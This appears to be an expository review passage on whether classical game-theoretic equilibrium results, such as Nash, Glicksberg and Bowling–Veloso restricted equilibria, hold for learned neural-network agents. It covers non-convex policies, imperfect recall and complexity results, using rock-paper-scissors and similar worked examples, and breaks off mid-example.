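# Do equilibrium results hold for learning AI agents? Existence, convergence and observed behaviour when strategies are non-convex and beliefs are learned

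## Equilibrium theorems and what learned agents change

Game theory studies situations in which each party's actions affect the others. Dasgupta and Maskin (2015) point out in *Debreu’s social equilibrium existence theorem* that the parties can be firms, nations and even genes, as well as people. Trained AI systems are a more recent addition. Daskalakis's lecture slides, *How to train deep neural nets to be strategic*, list fleets of robots, self-driving cars, pricing software, and systems that play poker and Diplomacy.

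Game theory's main tool for predicting behaviour is equilibrium, a state in which no player has a reason to change its strategy if the others keep theirs. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists equilibrium as one of three ways to forecast what powerful AI systems will do. The other two are extrapolation from the behaviour of present models and calculations for agents with limited computing power. Equilibrium forecasts rely on theorems from the 1950s and 1960s, whose assumptions often do not hold for neural networks.

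### Rock-paper-scissors and the basic terms

A game consists of players, each with a set of strategies and a payoff that depends on what all of them do. In rock-paper-scissors, the payoff is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Rock-paper-scissors has only one situation, so a policy is three probabilities $(r, p, s)$ that add up to 1. The set of all policies is a triangle with "always rock", "always paper" and "always scissors" at its corners. Game theorists call the corners pure strategies and all other points mixed strategies.

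Against an opponent with policy $(r', p', s')$, rock earns $s' - p'$ on average, paper earns $r' - s'$ and scissors earns $p' - r'$. The whole policy therefore earns

$$u = r(s'-p') + p(r'-s') + s(p'-r').$$

A best response is a strategy that earns a player the most, given what the others do. Suppose the opponent plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. On average, rock then earns 0, paper earns 1/4 and scissors loses 1/4, so the best response is to play paper always.

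A Nash equilibrium is a profile (one strategy for each player) in which no player gains by changing only its own strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, no pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium, because a player who is not winning would gain by switching to the action that beats the other's. In equilibrium, both players choose each action a third of the time. Every action then earns 0 on average, so neither player can gain by switching. Nash (1951) gave the general test that a profile is an equilibrium exactly when every pure strategy a player uses with positive probability is a best response to the other players' strategies. An equilibrium in which players randomize independently is called a mixed equilibrium.

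Coarse correlated equilibrium doesn't require players to randomize independently. It is a joint distribution over play from which no player gains by committing in advance to one fixed strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a referee could pick at random one of the six outcomes without a tie and tell each player privately which action to take. A player who ignores the referee and always plays rock still faces each action a third of the time and earns 0 on average, the same as by obeying. The other two actions give the same result, so the arrangement is a coarse correlated equilibrium. But it is a weak one, because the definition rules out only gains from commitments made before the referee speaks. A player told to play rock knows that the opponent has paper or scissors, and would do better by playing scissors.

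Regret is how much more a player would have earned with the best fixed strategy in hindsight. Suppose that over ten rounds of rock-paper-scissors the opponent played rock five times, paper three times and scissors twice, and the player finished 1 point ahead. Playing paper every time would have put the player 3 points ahead, so the regret is 2. If no player has positive regret over a record of play, the frequencies in that record form a coarse correlated equilibrium, because the two definitions impose the same inequality.

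The exploitability of a fixed policy is how much more opponents could gain by best responding to it than they would get in equilibrium. The rock-heavy policy above has an exploitability of 1/4, "always rock" has 1, and the even mixture has 0. Unlike regret, which depends on the opponents a player actually met, exploitability depends on the worst ones it could meet.

### Why the classical proofs work

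Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has an equilibrium if players may mix, meaning randomise over their actions. The proof needs each player's set of strategies to be convex and compact, and each player's payoff to be concave in their own strategy. A set is convex if it contains every blend of any two of its points, and compact if it is bounded and includes its edges. A payoff is concave if a blend of two strategies always earns at least the same blend of their payoffs.

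1. Give every player a non-empty, compact, convex strategy set, such as the triangle, and a continuous payoff that is concave in that player's own strategy.
2. For any profile, collect each player's best responses to it. There is always at least one, because a continuous function on a compact set has a maximum.
3. These sets are convex. If two strategies both earn the maximum $M$, then by concavity a blend of them earns at least $M$, and nothing earns more, so the blend is a best response too.
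4. Best responses do not vanish in the limit. If a sequence of profiles approaches a profile $P$, and best responses to them approach $Q$, then $Q$ is a best response to $P$. This follows from the continuity of the payoffs.
5. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem of 1941 covers exactly this situation: a map that sends each point of a compact convex set to a non-empty convex subset of it, with the limit property of step 4, sends some point to a set that contains that same point. A profile of this kind is a best response to itself, which makes it a Nash equilibrium.

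Nash's case is especially simple because expected payoffs are linear in a player's own probabilities, as in the formula for $u$ above, and linear functions are concave. Nash credited David Gale with the idea of using Kakutani's theorem. Debreu (1975) described Kakutani's theorem as the most powerful tool for existence proofs in economics.

Most of the trouble with neural networks will come from step 3. If a profile is a single number between 0 and 1, the graph of best responses to it starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it. A graph without gaps must therefore meet the diagonal, and any point where it does is an equilibrium. But best responses can jump between two quite different strategies when the player is indifferent between them. If every blend of the two is also a best response, a vertical segment fills the gap and the graph still meets the diagonal. If only the two ends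 are best responses, the graph can jump over the diagonal without meeting it, and there may be no equilibrium.

Gerard Debreu went beyond finite games in 1952 with *A social equilibrium existence theorem* (published online as Debreu, 2013). In his version, the actions of others may also limit what an agent can choose, and Nash's theorem is a special case. *Linear Regression Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam and Dhurandhar, 2020) states the form that machine-learning researchers mostly use. If every strategy set is compact and convex, and every payoff is continuous and concave in the player's own strategy, then an equilibrium exists in which nobody needs to randomise.

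In *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games*, Rosen (1965) proved that what he called strictly concave games have only one equilibrium. He also proved that players who continuously adjust their strategies according to a particular system of differential equations converge to it from any starting point. These results do not cover rock-paper-scissors, where payoffs are linear and so not strictly concave.

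Glicksberg (1952), in *A Further Generalization of the Kakutani Fixed Point Theorem*, showed that a mixed equilibrium exists if the sets of pure strategies are compact and the payoffs are continuous, even without concavity. A payoff may be a very irregular function of the pure strategies, but the expected payoff is linear in the probabilities a player assigns to them, and the set of all probability distributions is convex. Steps 1 to 5 then work in a space with infinitely many dimensions. The drawback, as Daskalakis notes, is that the equilibrium may spread its probability over uncountably many strategies. Glicksberg also observed that an equilibrium still exists if a player may use only some of the mixed strategies, as long as the permitted ones form a closed convex set.

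Compactness matters as well. Daskalakis points out that if two players each name a number and the larger one wins, there is no equilibrium even with mixing, because any distribution loses to one shifted far enough upwards. Learned weights can grow without bound in a similar way. Ahuja and colleagues studied two players who each choose the weights of a linear model, where the prediction uses the sum of the two. Suppose each player has a single weight, and one wants the sum to be 1 while the other wants it to be 2. At least one player will always want to change its weight, so no equilibrium exists. Their remedy was to bound the weights. If both weights must lie between −5 and 5, the player who wants 1 settles at −4 and the other at 5. The sum is then 1, and the player who wants 2 cannot raise its weight any further.

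### Three ways convexity fails

The strategy set itself may be non-convex, meaning that a blend of two available strategies may be unavailable. If two players of rock-paper-scissors cannot randomise, each has only three strategies with no mixtures between them, and the game has no equilibrium. But some games with non-convex strategy sets do have equilibria. In *Pure Strategy Nash Equilibrium Points and the Lefschetz Fixed Point Theorem*, Tesfatsion proved that equilibria exist for a class of games whose strategy sets may even consist of separate pieces. The proof uses a different fixed-point theorem from the classical proof, which assumes convexity.

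An equilibrium can exist even when payoffs are non-concave on a convex strategy set. Suppose two players each choose a number between −1 and 1, and both receive $e^{-(x_1-x_2)^2}$, a bell curve that peaks when the numbers match. The curve is not concave in its tails, but each player has exactly one best response, which is to copy the other, and any matching pair is an equilibrium. Textbook versions of the theorem therefore require a weaker condition than concavity: for any given payoff, the strategies that earn at least that payoff must form a convex set.

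Even on a convex strategy set, the proof fails if a player's best responses don't form a convex set. Daskalakis gives a small example. Two players again choose numbers between −1 and 1; player 1 earns $(x_1 - x_2)^2$ and player 2 loses the same amount, so player 1 wants the numbers to be far apart and player 2 wants them to be close. When player 2 chooses 0, player 1's best responses are −1 and 1, which both earn 1, but their midpoint, 0, earns nothing. There is no equilibrium in fixed numbers, because player 2 always wants to match player 1, and player 1 wants to move away whenever they match. Glicksberg's theorem still guarantees a mixed equilibrium, in which player 1 chooses −1 or 1 with equal probability and player 2 chooses 0.

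If a player's strategy set is convex but the set of best responses is not, the payoff must be non-concave, by the contrapositive of step 3. A non-concave payoff can still give a convex set of best responses, as in the bell curve example.

### Weights and policies

A neural network computes its policy from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Its strategy can be defined as either the weights or the policy. The choice matters because the same network can have a convex strategy set with non-concave payoffs when the strategy is the weights, and a non-convex strategy set with linear payoffs when it is the policy.

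A toy network has a single weight $w$ between 0 and 1, and plays rock with probability $w^2$, paper with probability $2w(1-w)$ and scissors with probability $(1-w)^2$. Its set of weights is an interval, which is convex and compact. Against an opponent who always plays scissors, the network earns $3w^2 - 2w$, which is 0 at $w=0$ and 1 at $w=1$, but −1/4 at $w=1/2$, where concavity would require at least 1/2. The network's policies form a curve through the triangle of mixed strategies, from "always scissors" to "always rock". This set of policies is not convex, because an equal mix of rock and scissors is a blend of the two endpoints but is not on the curve. The equal mix of all three actions, which was the equilibrium of the original game, is not on the curve either.

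If both players use this network, no pair of fixed weights is an equilibrium. The game is symmetric and one player's gain is the other's loss, so if there were an equilibrium, there would also be one with equal weights. But at any shared weight $v$ above 0, a player gains by lowering its weight slightly, because the slope of its payoff in its own weight, $-2(1 - 3v + 3v^2)$, is always negative. At 0, both players always play scissors, and either could win every round by jumping to $w = 1$. A small step away from 0 loses, so two copies that start from the same weight and follow the slope will get stuck at 0. Game theorists call this a first-order Nash equilibrium, a point where no player can raise its payoff, to first order, by a small change.

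Glicksberg's theorem still applies, and the mixed equilibrium is easy to write down here. Before each round, a player tosses a coin to choose between a network with weight 0.21 and one with weight 0.79, and so plays each action a third of the time (up to rounding). This strategy is a lottery over networks with a fresh private draw every round, so a developer who deploys one trained network does not implement it.

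Real networks have millions of weights or more, and Daskalakis likewise describes the general case as one where players choose high-dimensional parameters and their payoffs are non-concave in those parameters. His recurring example is the generative adversarial network, in which one network produces fake images and another is trained to tell them from real ones.

Redescribing a game can remove the difficulty. Daskalakis, in *Game Theory & Machine Learning*, notes that games played over several moves, such as poker, are non-concave in their usual form but become concave after an efficiently computable change of variables. In the usual form, a player sets a probability at each decision, and payoffs involve products of these probabilities. If the player instead sets probabilities for whole sequences of its own moves, the payoff becomes linear and the set of options stays convex. Describing the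 toy network by its policies instead of its weights also makes the payoff linear, but the set of options is no longer convex.

Payoffs depend on a network's weights only through its policy, so whether an equilibrium in fixed weights exists depends only on which policies the network can produce. A more flexible network, with separately adjustable scores for rock, paper and scissors, can play the equilibrium by choosing each move with equal probability. Its payoffs are still non-concave in its weights, which complicates training but does not rule out the equilibrium. When a network cannot play every policy, the natural weaker notion is a restricted equilibrium, in which no player gains by switching to another policy it can play.

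### Where beliefs come in

A player can only respond to what it expects the others to do. In a Nash equilibrium, each strategy is a best response to what the others actually do, so players who choose by best responding must have correct expectations. The existence theorems do not show how players would form these expectations.

A trained agent has to estimate how its opponent plays. Some agents do this explicitly, for instance by counting how often the opponent has played rock and responding to the frequencies. In others, the estimate is implicit in the weights: a network trained against opponents that favour rock learns to play paper without storing a separate estimate of how often they play rock. In rock-paper-scissors, a small error in either kind of estimate can make the agent's policy maximally exploitable. Suppose the opponent plays each move with equal probability, but the agent estimates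 34 percent rock, 33 percent paper and 33 percent scissors. Its unique best response to that estimate is to always play paper, which loses every round if the opponent switches to scissors.

The other agents are also learning. In rock-paper-scissors, by the time the first agent has settled on paper, its opponent may have switched to scissors, so the first agent's estimate is based on a strategy its opponent no longer uses. Some theorems give conditions under which beliefs still become accurate. The main condition is that an agent's initial beliefs give positive probability to the way the others actually play (the "grain of truth").

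### Three questions and four kinds of evidence

Such agents raise three separate questions. Does an equilibrium exist among the strategies that the agents can actually play? If so, does their learning converge to it? And if it does not exist, or learning does not reach it, what do the agents do instead? The toy network shows why these questions need separate answers, since its only equilibria are lotteries and following the slope can lead it to play scissors forever.

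Proofs can settle existence and convergence for every game that meets their assumptions, but not whether a particular trained system meets them. Simulations show where a given learning rule ends up in a given game, including games that no theorem covers, but the results may not hold for other rules or games. Experiments on trained agents can show that a system is out of equilibrium by finding one profitable deviation. Failing to find one is much weaker evidence that the system is in equilibrium, since a better search might succeed. Field data show what deployed systems do when real money is at stake, but outsiders rarely see the payoffs or the policies, which they need to work out anyone's best response.

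## Existence proofs for agents that cannot play every policy

Bowling and Veloso (2011), in *Existence of Multiagent Equilibria with Limited Agents*, introduced the restricted equilibrium, in which no player gains by switching to another policy it can play, and asked when one exists. They worked with stochastic games. In each state of such a game, the players choose actions at the same time, and their joint action determines each player's reward and the probabilities of the next state. Each player tries to maximise its expected total reward from a given starting state, where a reward $t$ steps ahead is weighted by $\gamma^t$, with a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1.

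A. M. Fink proved in 1964 that a game of this kind with finitely many states and actions always has an equilibrium if players can use every policy.

### What limits an agent

Some limits are physical, such as a robot's broken motor or sensors that cannot distinguish two states. Designers choose others to make learning feasible, for example by having agents explore at random some of the time, reusing the solution to a subproblem, or describing the policy with far fewer parameters than there are states.

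Some of these limits do not rule out an equilibrium, because the limited agent can be treated as an unlimited agent in a slightly different game. A robot with a broken motor plays a game with one fewer action. An agent that picks a random action 5 percent of the time plays a game with slightly noisier transitions and rewards. The altered game is still a stochastic game, so it has an equilibrium, where no player can do better by changing its own policy within its limits.

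Parameterised policies and state aliasing do not fit this description. With state aliasing, an agent cannot distinguish two states and, without memory, must use the same action probabilities in both. Bowling and Veloso model such limits as a restricted policy space, which is a non-empty, compact subset of all policies. For a neural network, this subset contains the policies it can produce with different weights.

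Whether a restricted equilibrium exists matters for learning. Algorithms such as Nash-Q compute an equilibrium at every step, and they cannot do this if none exists. Other algorithms look for a best response to the other players. If two of these converge while playing each other, they must have converged to an equilibrium, so they can never converge where none exists. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, has this problem in many games because it learns only deterministic policies.

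### Two restrictions in rock-paper-scissors

The simplest case without a restricted equilibrium is rock-paper-scissors between players who cannot randomise, as described in the first section. If a restriction leaves an ordinary Nash equilibrium available, that equilibrium is also a restricted equilibrium, because a player who cannot gain by switching to any policy cannot gain by switching to a permitted one.

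A restriction can also exclude the original game's Nash equilibrium but leave a different one. Suppose one player in rock-paper-scissors must play paper exactly half the time but can divide the other half between rock and scissors. Its best choice is rock 1/3, paper 1/2 and scissors 1/6. Against this, the unrestricted opponent loses 1/3 on average with rock and earns 1/6 with either paper or scissors. In equilibrium, the opponent plays paper a third of the time and scissors the rest, which makes the restricted player indifferent between rock and scissors. The restricted player loses an average of 1/6 per round, compared with 0 in the ordinary game.

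Bowling and Veloso ran this game with a learning algorithm called WoLF-PHC, which gradually shifts a policy towards better actions and varies its learning rate because the other player is learning too. Both policies converged to the restricted equilibrium, and the unrestricted learner earned its 1/6, even though it had no information about its opponent's limit. Learners also converged to the restricted equilibrium in Colonel Blotto, where two players divide regiments between two battlefields. When the stronger player had to place two of its four regiments at random, the weaker player's average result rose from −14/9 to 0, and learning converged about four times as fast. Both games have a single state, and theory already guaranteed a restricted equilibrium in each. The experiments therefore show that learners can find such an equilibrium, but they don't test what learners do when none exists.

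Restricting a player's choices can never help that player in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, but it can in other games. Suppose two people want to attend a concert together, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. If the Bach lover cannot choose Stravinsky, the other does best to choose Bach too.

### A convex policy set without an equilibrium

Unlike deterministic policies, the policies that play paper half the time form a convex set. Bowling and Veloso show that convexity does not guarantee an equilibrium, using an example they credit to Martin Zinkevich.

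Two players, Row and Column, start in a hall, move to either a left or a right room, and then return to the hall. Row's actions are U and D, and Column's are L and R. In the hall, only Column's action matters. L leads to the left room with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and to the right room with a small probability $\varepsilon$, and R does the reverse. In the left room, Column pays Row 1 if Row plays D and Column plays R. In the right room, Column pays Row 1 if Row plays U and Column plays L. All other payoffs are zero. If Column can see which room it is in, it can avoid paying by playing L in the left room and R in the right one.

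Now suppose that neither player can tell the three states apart. Row must play U with the same probability $u$ everywhere, and Column must play L with the same probability $q$ everywhere, with a fresh random draw each time. These policies form a convex set, because a blend of two policies that are the same in every state is also the same in every state. Column's expected payment per round trip is

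$$C = (1-u)(1-q)\,[\varepsilon + q(1-2\varepsilon)] \;+\; u\,q\,[1-\varepsilon-q(1-2\varepsilon)],$$

where the square brackets contain the probabilities of being in the left and right rooms. Multiplied out, the term in $q^2$ is $-(1-2\varepsilon)q^2$. For any $u$, then, the payment is a hump-shaped function of $q$, and Column, who wants it to be low, must choose one of the ends. If $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and Row plays U half the time, "always L" and "always R" both cost 0.05 per trip, but an even mixture costs 0.25. A Column player who mixes chooses a room with one draw and an action with another, and the two often don't fit together.

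Column's best responses are therefore always deterministic, and no deterministic policy is stable. If Column always plays L, it pays only in the right room when Row plays U, so Row always plays U. Column then avoids all payments by switching to R. Row responds by switching to D, and Column goes back to L.

Convexity is not enough here because Column uses the same probability twice on one trip. As noted in the first section, games over several moves become linear if players choose probabilities for whole sequences of moves. This doesn't help Column, whose choice of $q$ gives LL probability $q^2$, LR and RL probability $q(1-q)$ each, and RR probability $(1-q)^2$. As $q$ varies, these probabilities form a curve, so the strategy set in the linear description is not convex.

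### Conditions that restore existence

The fixed-point argument requires both the set of policies and the set of best responses to be convex. Bowling and Veloso prove that these two properties are sufficient for an equilibrium to exist, then look for games and restrictions that have both.

In a game with one state, any convex set of policies will do, because payoffs are linear in a player's own probabilities.

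With several states, it is enough for the policy set to be statewise convex, meaning that the player has a convex set of options in each state and can choose from it independently of its choices in other states. If one policy does better from state A and another from state B, the player can follow whichever is better in each state, so some policy is best from every state at once. Any two such policies have the same value in every state. Those values also satisfy the equations for the value of a blend of the two policies, and these equations have only one solution, so the blend is just as good. The paper's example is a group of robots in a building that make choices only at hallway intersections and follow fixed routines in between.

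Ordinary convexity is also enough if no player's actions influence the next state. A policy then affects only the rewards, not the sequence of states, so the total reward is linear in the policy. Bowling and Veloso give the example of a space probe on a fixed trajectory, where each instrument decides when to collect data. If a single player controls the transitions, that player needs a statewise convex policy set, while a convex set is enough for every other player. Their example is a railway company competing with a trucking company. Only the railway's slow investment in track changes the state, since trucks can move to new routes almost immediately.

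When all players receive identical payoffs, a restricted equilibrium exists for policy sets of any shape, as long as they are compact. The common payoff is a continuous function of the joint policy, so it has a maximum, and at the maximum no player can gain by switching policies. This result covers teams of neural networks with bounded weights and a shared reward, if their policies vary continuously with the weights. Learning may still fail to find the maximum, and the same team may have other restricted equilibria that are much worse.

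Statewise convexity would be the most useful condition for networks with conflicting goals, because it puts no limits on the game beyond discounting, but networks rarely satisfy it. Bowling and Veloso point out that parameterised policies are useful because they have far fewer parameters than there are states. With so few parameters, changing the weights to alter the policy in one state will usually alter it in others.

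Most networks do not have a convex policy set. For example, a network with one weight $w$ might choose some action with probability $1/(1+e^{-w})$ in state A and $1/(1+e^{-2w})$ in state B. At $w=0$ both probabilities are 0.50, and at $w=2$ they are 0.88 and 0.98. No weight produces the halfway blend of 0.69 and 0.74, because the weight that gives 0.69 in state A gives 0.83 in state B. The proofs therefore do not guarantee an equilibrium for such a network. A particular game may still have one, because these conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

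### Players who forget

Column struggles in the hall-and-rooms game partly because it cannot remember which action it has just played in the hall. If it could, it could repeat that action in the room and would rarely pay. Game theorists say that a player has imperfect recall if it forgets what it earlier knew or did. They usually describe such games as trees of possible moves, and group together the decision points that a player cannot tell apart. A policy, which they call a behavioural strategy, then has one set of action probabilities for each group.

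*Existence of Nash equilibria in finite extensive form games with imperfect recall* (Wichardt, 2008) describes a finite game with no equilibrium in behavioural strategies. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a variant of it as a penalty shoot-out. The shooter chooses left or right before the whistle and again just before the kick, but by then has forgotten the first choice. The shot works only if the two choices match, and the goalkeeper has to guess which way the ball will go.

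Suppose a goal is worth 2 to the shooter, a save 0 and a mismatch between the shooter's two choices −1, and the goalkeeper gets the negative of each. If the goalkeeper dives each way half the time, a shooter who chooses left both times or right both times earns 1 on average. A shooter who randomises at either point sometimes gets a mismatch and earns less. The shooter's best responses are therefore always deterministic, whatever the goalkeeper does. But a goalkeeper who faces a deterministic shooter dives the right way every time, and the shooter then wants to switch sides, so there is no equilibrium.

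Čermák, Bošanský and Pěchouček (2016), in *Solution Concepts in A-Loss Recall Games*, studied a milder form of forgetting, in which every loss of information can be traced to a player forgetting its own action, as in the shoot-out. They proved that a two-player game with such forgetting, in which no decision point recurs within one play, has an equilibrium in behavioural strategies exactly when the same game with perfect memory has an equilibrium that doesn't use the forgotten information. A shooter with perfect memory would pick a side at random and then repeat it, which requires remembering the first choice. The theorem therefore confirms that the game with a forgetful shooter has no equilibrium in behavioural strategies. In games with other kinds of forgetting, an equilibrium that ignores the lost information is sufficient but not necessary.

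Tewolde and colleagues argue that AI systems are often deliberately designed to forget. The first programs to beat top professionals at no-limit Texas hold'em planned with a simplified model of the game that discarded unimportant details of the past. A driving assistant might have to judge a driver's skill without being allowed to store data about them. Developers might also test an agent in simulation and then deploy it without any record of what it did there.

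Language-model agents with a limited context window can have imperfect recall in the same sense. If an agent loses only the record of its own random choices, a best response can still be computed efficiently, as in the case Čermák and colleagues studied. An agent that forgets an opponent's move after responding to it generally falls outside that case, and computing a best response is then NP-hard in the worst case, which means that no efficient method is known or expected.

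### Deciding whether an equilibrium exists

An equilibrium is not guaranteed to exist, and Tewolde and colleagues show that checking whether a given game has one is hard in general, even for two-player zero-sum games. Deciding whether an exact equilibrium exists is at least as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. They also considered the easier task of distinguishing games with an equilibrium from games without even an approximate one. This task is complete for the complexity class $\Sigma_2^P$, which computer scientists believe is harder than NP, so a solver for NP-complete problems would probably not be enough.

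Their proof builds a larger game around the shoot-out. One player first decides whether to stop or continue, and continuing leads with some probability to the shoot-out and otherwise to a second game. That player cannot continue in any equilibrium, because the shoot-out has no equilibrium. Whether stopping is a best response depends on what the opponent can achieve in the second game, and the proof uses a second game where this is hard to work out. Such results concern the worst case, and the same paper gives a polynomial-time algorithm for games where the total number of actions across all decision points is bounded by a constant.

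A zero-sum game has an equilibrium exactly when the most that one player can guarantee itself equals the least to which the other can hold it. Tewolde and colleagues point out that this criterion is valid for any family of strategies, so it also applies to two neural networks with bounded weights. In the shoot-out, the shooter can guarantee only 0, and the goalkeeper can hold the shooter only to 1. In the hall-and-rooms game with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, Row can guarantee only 0.05 per trip, and Column can hold Row only to 0.1, so neither game has an equilibrium. If the gap between the two values is small, there is a strategy profile from which neither player can gain much by deviating.

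Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018), in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, prove that every finite game has a weaker kind of equilibrium, which treats a forgetful player as several selves, each taking the others' behaviour as given. Tewolde and colleagues study a version in which a player reconsiders one decision at a time. Its equilibria are exactly the first-order Nash equilibria, the profiles in which each player's policy meets the first-order conditions for a maximum. Finding one is about as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of an ordinary matrix game.

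The guarantee is weak because a player may need to change several decisions together to do better. In the shoot-out, everyone randomising evenly at every decision is a first-order Nash equilibrium. The shooter earns 0 and cannot improve by changing either choice alone, but would earn 1 by choosing left both times. The payoff a player misses in this way can be arbitrarily large, even in games with a single player.

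### Drawing a whole policy at random

The shooter could also toss a coin before the game to decide between shooting left twice and shooting right twice. This earns 1 on average whichever way the goalkeeper dives, and it is an equilibrium if the goalkeeper randomises evenly. Column can likewise toss a coin to choose between "always L" and "always R". If Row plays U half the time, neither player can gain by switching, and Column loses 0.05 per trip.

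Glicksberg's theorem shows that allowing lotteries over whole policies restores the existence of an equilibrium for any compact policy sets with continuous payoffs. If players remember everything, any lottery over deterministic plans has an equivalent policy that randomises separately at each decision, so lotteries add nothing to ordinary policies. This equivalence can fail under imperfect recall or a shared set of weights.

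However, a player using the lottery must act on the same draw throughout the game. Tewolde and colleagues set mixed strategies aside because an agent that can coordinate its decisions in this way has a form of memory. Bowling and Veloso also preferred policies that randomise in each state. They thought it artificial for a learning agent to commit to one deterministic policy at the start, and noted that lotteries take far more numbers to describe. With 3 actions and 10 states, a policy that randomises in each state needs about 30 probabilities, while a lottery over all deterministic policies needs 59,049.

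The draw must also stay secret. Suppose Column tosses its coin once, gets L, and then makes hundreds of trips. An opponent who keeps a record will soon notice that Column always plays L and will answer with U every time. Column then loses 0.1 per trip, the same as if it had never tossed the coin. The equilibrium analysis excludes this case by assuming that Row's policy cannot depend on the past. *Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games* (2025) questions that assumption for real opponents, about whom an agent often knows little. A new draw for every trip would solve the problem, but Column would need to know when a trip begins.

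A developer who deploys one set of weights can therefore implement the lottery only under certain conditions. Sampling each action from the network's output probabilities is enough in rock-paper-scissors, where there is one decision per round. In the shoot-out, separate draws cause the mismatches, so the network would need to receive a random number at the start of each game, keep it in memory or context, and have learned to act on it consistently. A language model that can still see its earlier outputs can use its first sampled choice in place of the random number. If the network keeps neither a random number nor its earlier outputs, the developer would have to keep several networks and choose one at random for each game.

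### When randomising has a cost

Even a player with perfect memory may find that randomising takes too much computation. *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall* (Halpern and Pass, 2022) studies players who forget, but Halpern and Pass have also studied what they call machine games, in which each player chooses a program and loses utility for the computation it uses.

Suppose that rock-paper-scissors is played by programs, and that we deduct 1 from a player's payoff if its program always plays the same action and 2 if it randomises. Against any opponent, some fixed action earns at least as much as any mixture before the deduction, and more after it, so no player would randomise in equilibrium. But rock-paper-scissors has no equilibrium without randomising, so this game has none at all. The usual existence proof fails because the deduction jumps as soon as a player puts any probability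 on another action, which makes the payoff discontinuous.

The argument works for any penalty on randomising above zero, but a small penalty has little effect in practice. If randomising lowers a player's payoff by only 0.001, and both players choose each action a third of the time, neither can gain more than 0.001 by switching, so this is still an approximate equilibrium. An exact equilibrium also exists if the penalty applies only to the programs and not to choosing randomly between them. With finitely many programs, this is an ordinary finite game, so Nash's theorem applies. For a neural network that already outputs action probabilities, drawing a random action takes almost no computation, so the penalty is more likely to come from storing and running several networks.

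## Existence and hardness proofs when payoffs are non-concave

The problems in the previous section arose because the networks could not play every policy. If the strategy is the network's weights instead, the strategy set is usually convex, but the payoffs are non-concave. Glicksberg's theorem still shows that a mixed equilibrium exists, but it gives no practical way to find one, so researchers have looked for weaker kinds of equilibrium that learning agents could reach.

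### A chase on an interval

Suppose two players choose numbers $x$ and $y$ between 0 and 1. Player 1 earns $(x-y)^2$ and player 2 loses the same amount, so player 1 wants the numbers to be far apart and player 2 wants them to match. This is the game from the first section on a different interval. *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) uses it as its simplest example of a min-max problem (one player minimises a function that the other maximises) with no solution.

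As before, no pair of fixed numbers is an equilibrium. Whenever the numbers differ, player 2 gains by matching. Whenever they match, player 1 gains by moving to the farther end of the interval, which is at least 1/2 away and gives a payoff of at least 1/4.

There is a mixed equilibrium. If player 1 chooses 0 or 1 with equal probability, player 2 loses on average

$$\tfrac12 y^2 + \tfrac12 (1-y)^2 = \tfrac14 + (y-\tfrac12)^2,$$

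which is lowest at $y = 1/2$. If player 2 chooses 1/2, player 1 earns $(x-\tfrac12)^2$, which is highest at the two ends. Neither player can gain, and the value of the game is 1/4.

The slope of each player's payoff in its own number is $2(x-y)$. This is zero whenever $x = y$, so every such point is a first-order Nash equilibrium. No other point qualifies, because player 2 can always improve by moving towards $x$. From $x = y$, a step of size $\delta$ gains player 1 only $\delta^2$, or 0.01 for a step of 0.1, while the jump gains at least 0.25. Learners that start exactly at $x = y$ and follow the slope never move, though learners that start elsewhere may behave differently.

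### What a theory of non-concave games should offer

In *On Tractable Φ-Equilibria in Non-Concave Games*, Cai, Daskalakis and colleagues (2024) start from Daskalakis's 2022 question of whether there is a theory of non-concave games, and which solution concepts in it are meaningful, universal and tractable. A solution concept defines a stable outcome, such as Nash equilibrium, and a universal one exists in every game. In his slides, Daskalakis adds that players should be able to verify a solution using what they know about their own payoffs, and reach it efficiently with gradient descent or a similarly light method.

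Two notions of hardness matter for the last requirement. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, even if finding them takes very long. "Quickly" means in time polynomial in the problem's size. A problem is NP-hard if a quick algorithm for it would yield quick algorithms for every problem in NP, including the travelling salesman problem.

PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, because each can be recast as finding the end of a path. The paths run through a huge but finite set of points joined by arrows, with at most one arrow into each point and at most one out. One known point has an arrow out and none in. Following the arrows from there must lead to an end, because the path can never return to a point it has already visited. The task is to find any end of a path other than the known starting point. The path may be exponentially long, and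 nobody knows a shortcut that always works. A problem is PPAD-hard if a quick algorithm for it would solve every problem in PPAD quickly. Computing approximate fixed points of continuous functions and computing mixed equilibria of ordinary finite games are both PPAD-hard. PPAD-hardness is weaker evidence of difficulty than NP-hardness, because a quick algorithm for an NP-hard problem would also solve the PPAD problems quickly, while nobody has shown the reverse.

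Cai and colleagues compare the candidate solution concepts for games with convex, compact strategy sets and smooth payoffs. The last column below shows how each concept applies to the chase game.

| Solution concept | Always exists? | Finding one, or checking that one exists | Player 1's average payoff in the chase game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | No | NP-hard | No equilibrium |
| Mixed equilibrium | Yes | NP-hard | 1/4 |
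| Coarse correlated equilibrium | Yes | NP-hard | 1/4 |
| Strict local Nash equilibrium (no gain from any small enough change) | No | NP-hard | No equilibrium |
| Second-order local Nash equilibrium (no gain as judged by slope and curvature) | No | NP-hard | No equilibrium |
| First-order Nash equilibrium (no gain as judged by slope) | Yes | PPAD-hard | 0 |

The NP-hard entries already apply to games with one player. An equilibrium of such a game is a maximum of the player's payoff, and even recognising a local maximum of a quadratic function of many variables is NP-hard.

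Mixed equilibria can also be impossible to write down as a finite list. Cai and colleagues give an example from Samuel Karlin's 1959 textbook. In one version of it, two players choose $x$ and $y$ between 0 and 1, and player 2 pays player 1

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{2^n}\left(x^n - \frac{1}{n+1}\right)\left(y^n - \frac{1}{n+1}\right).$$

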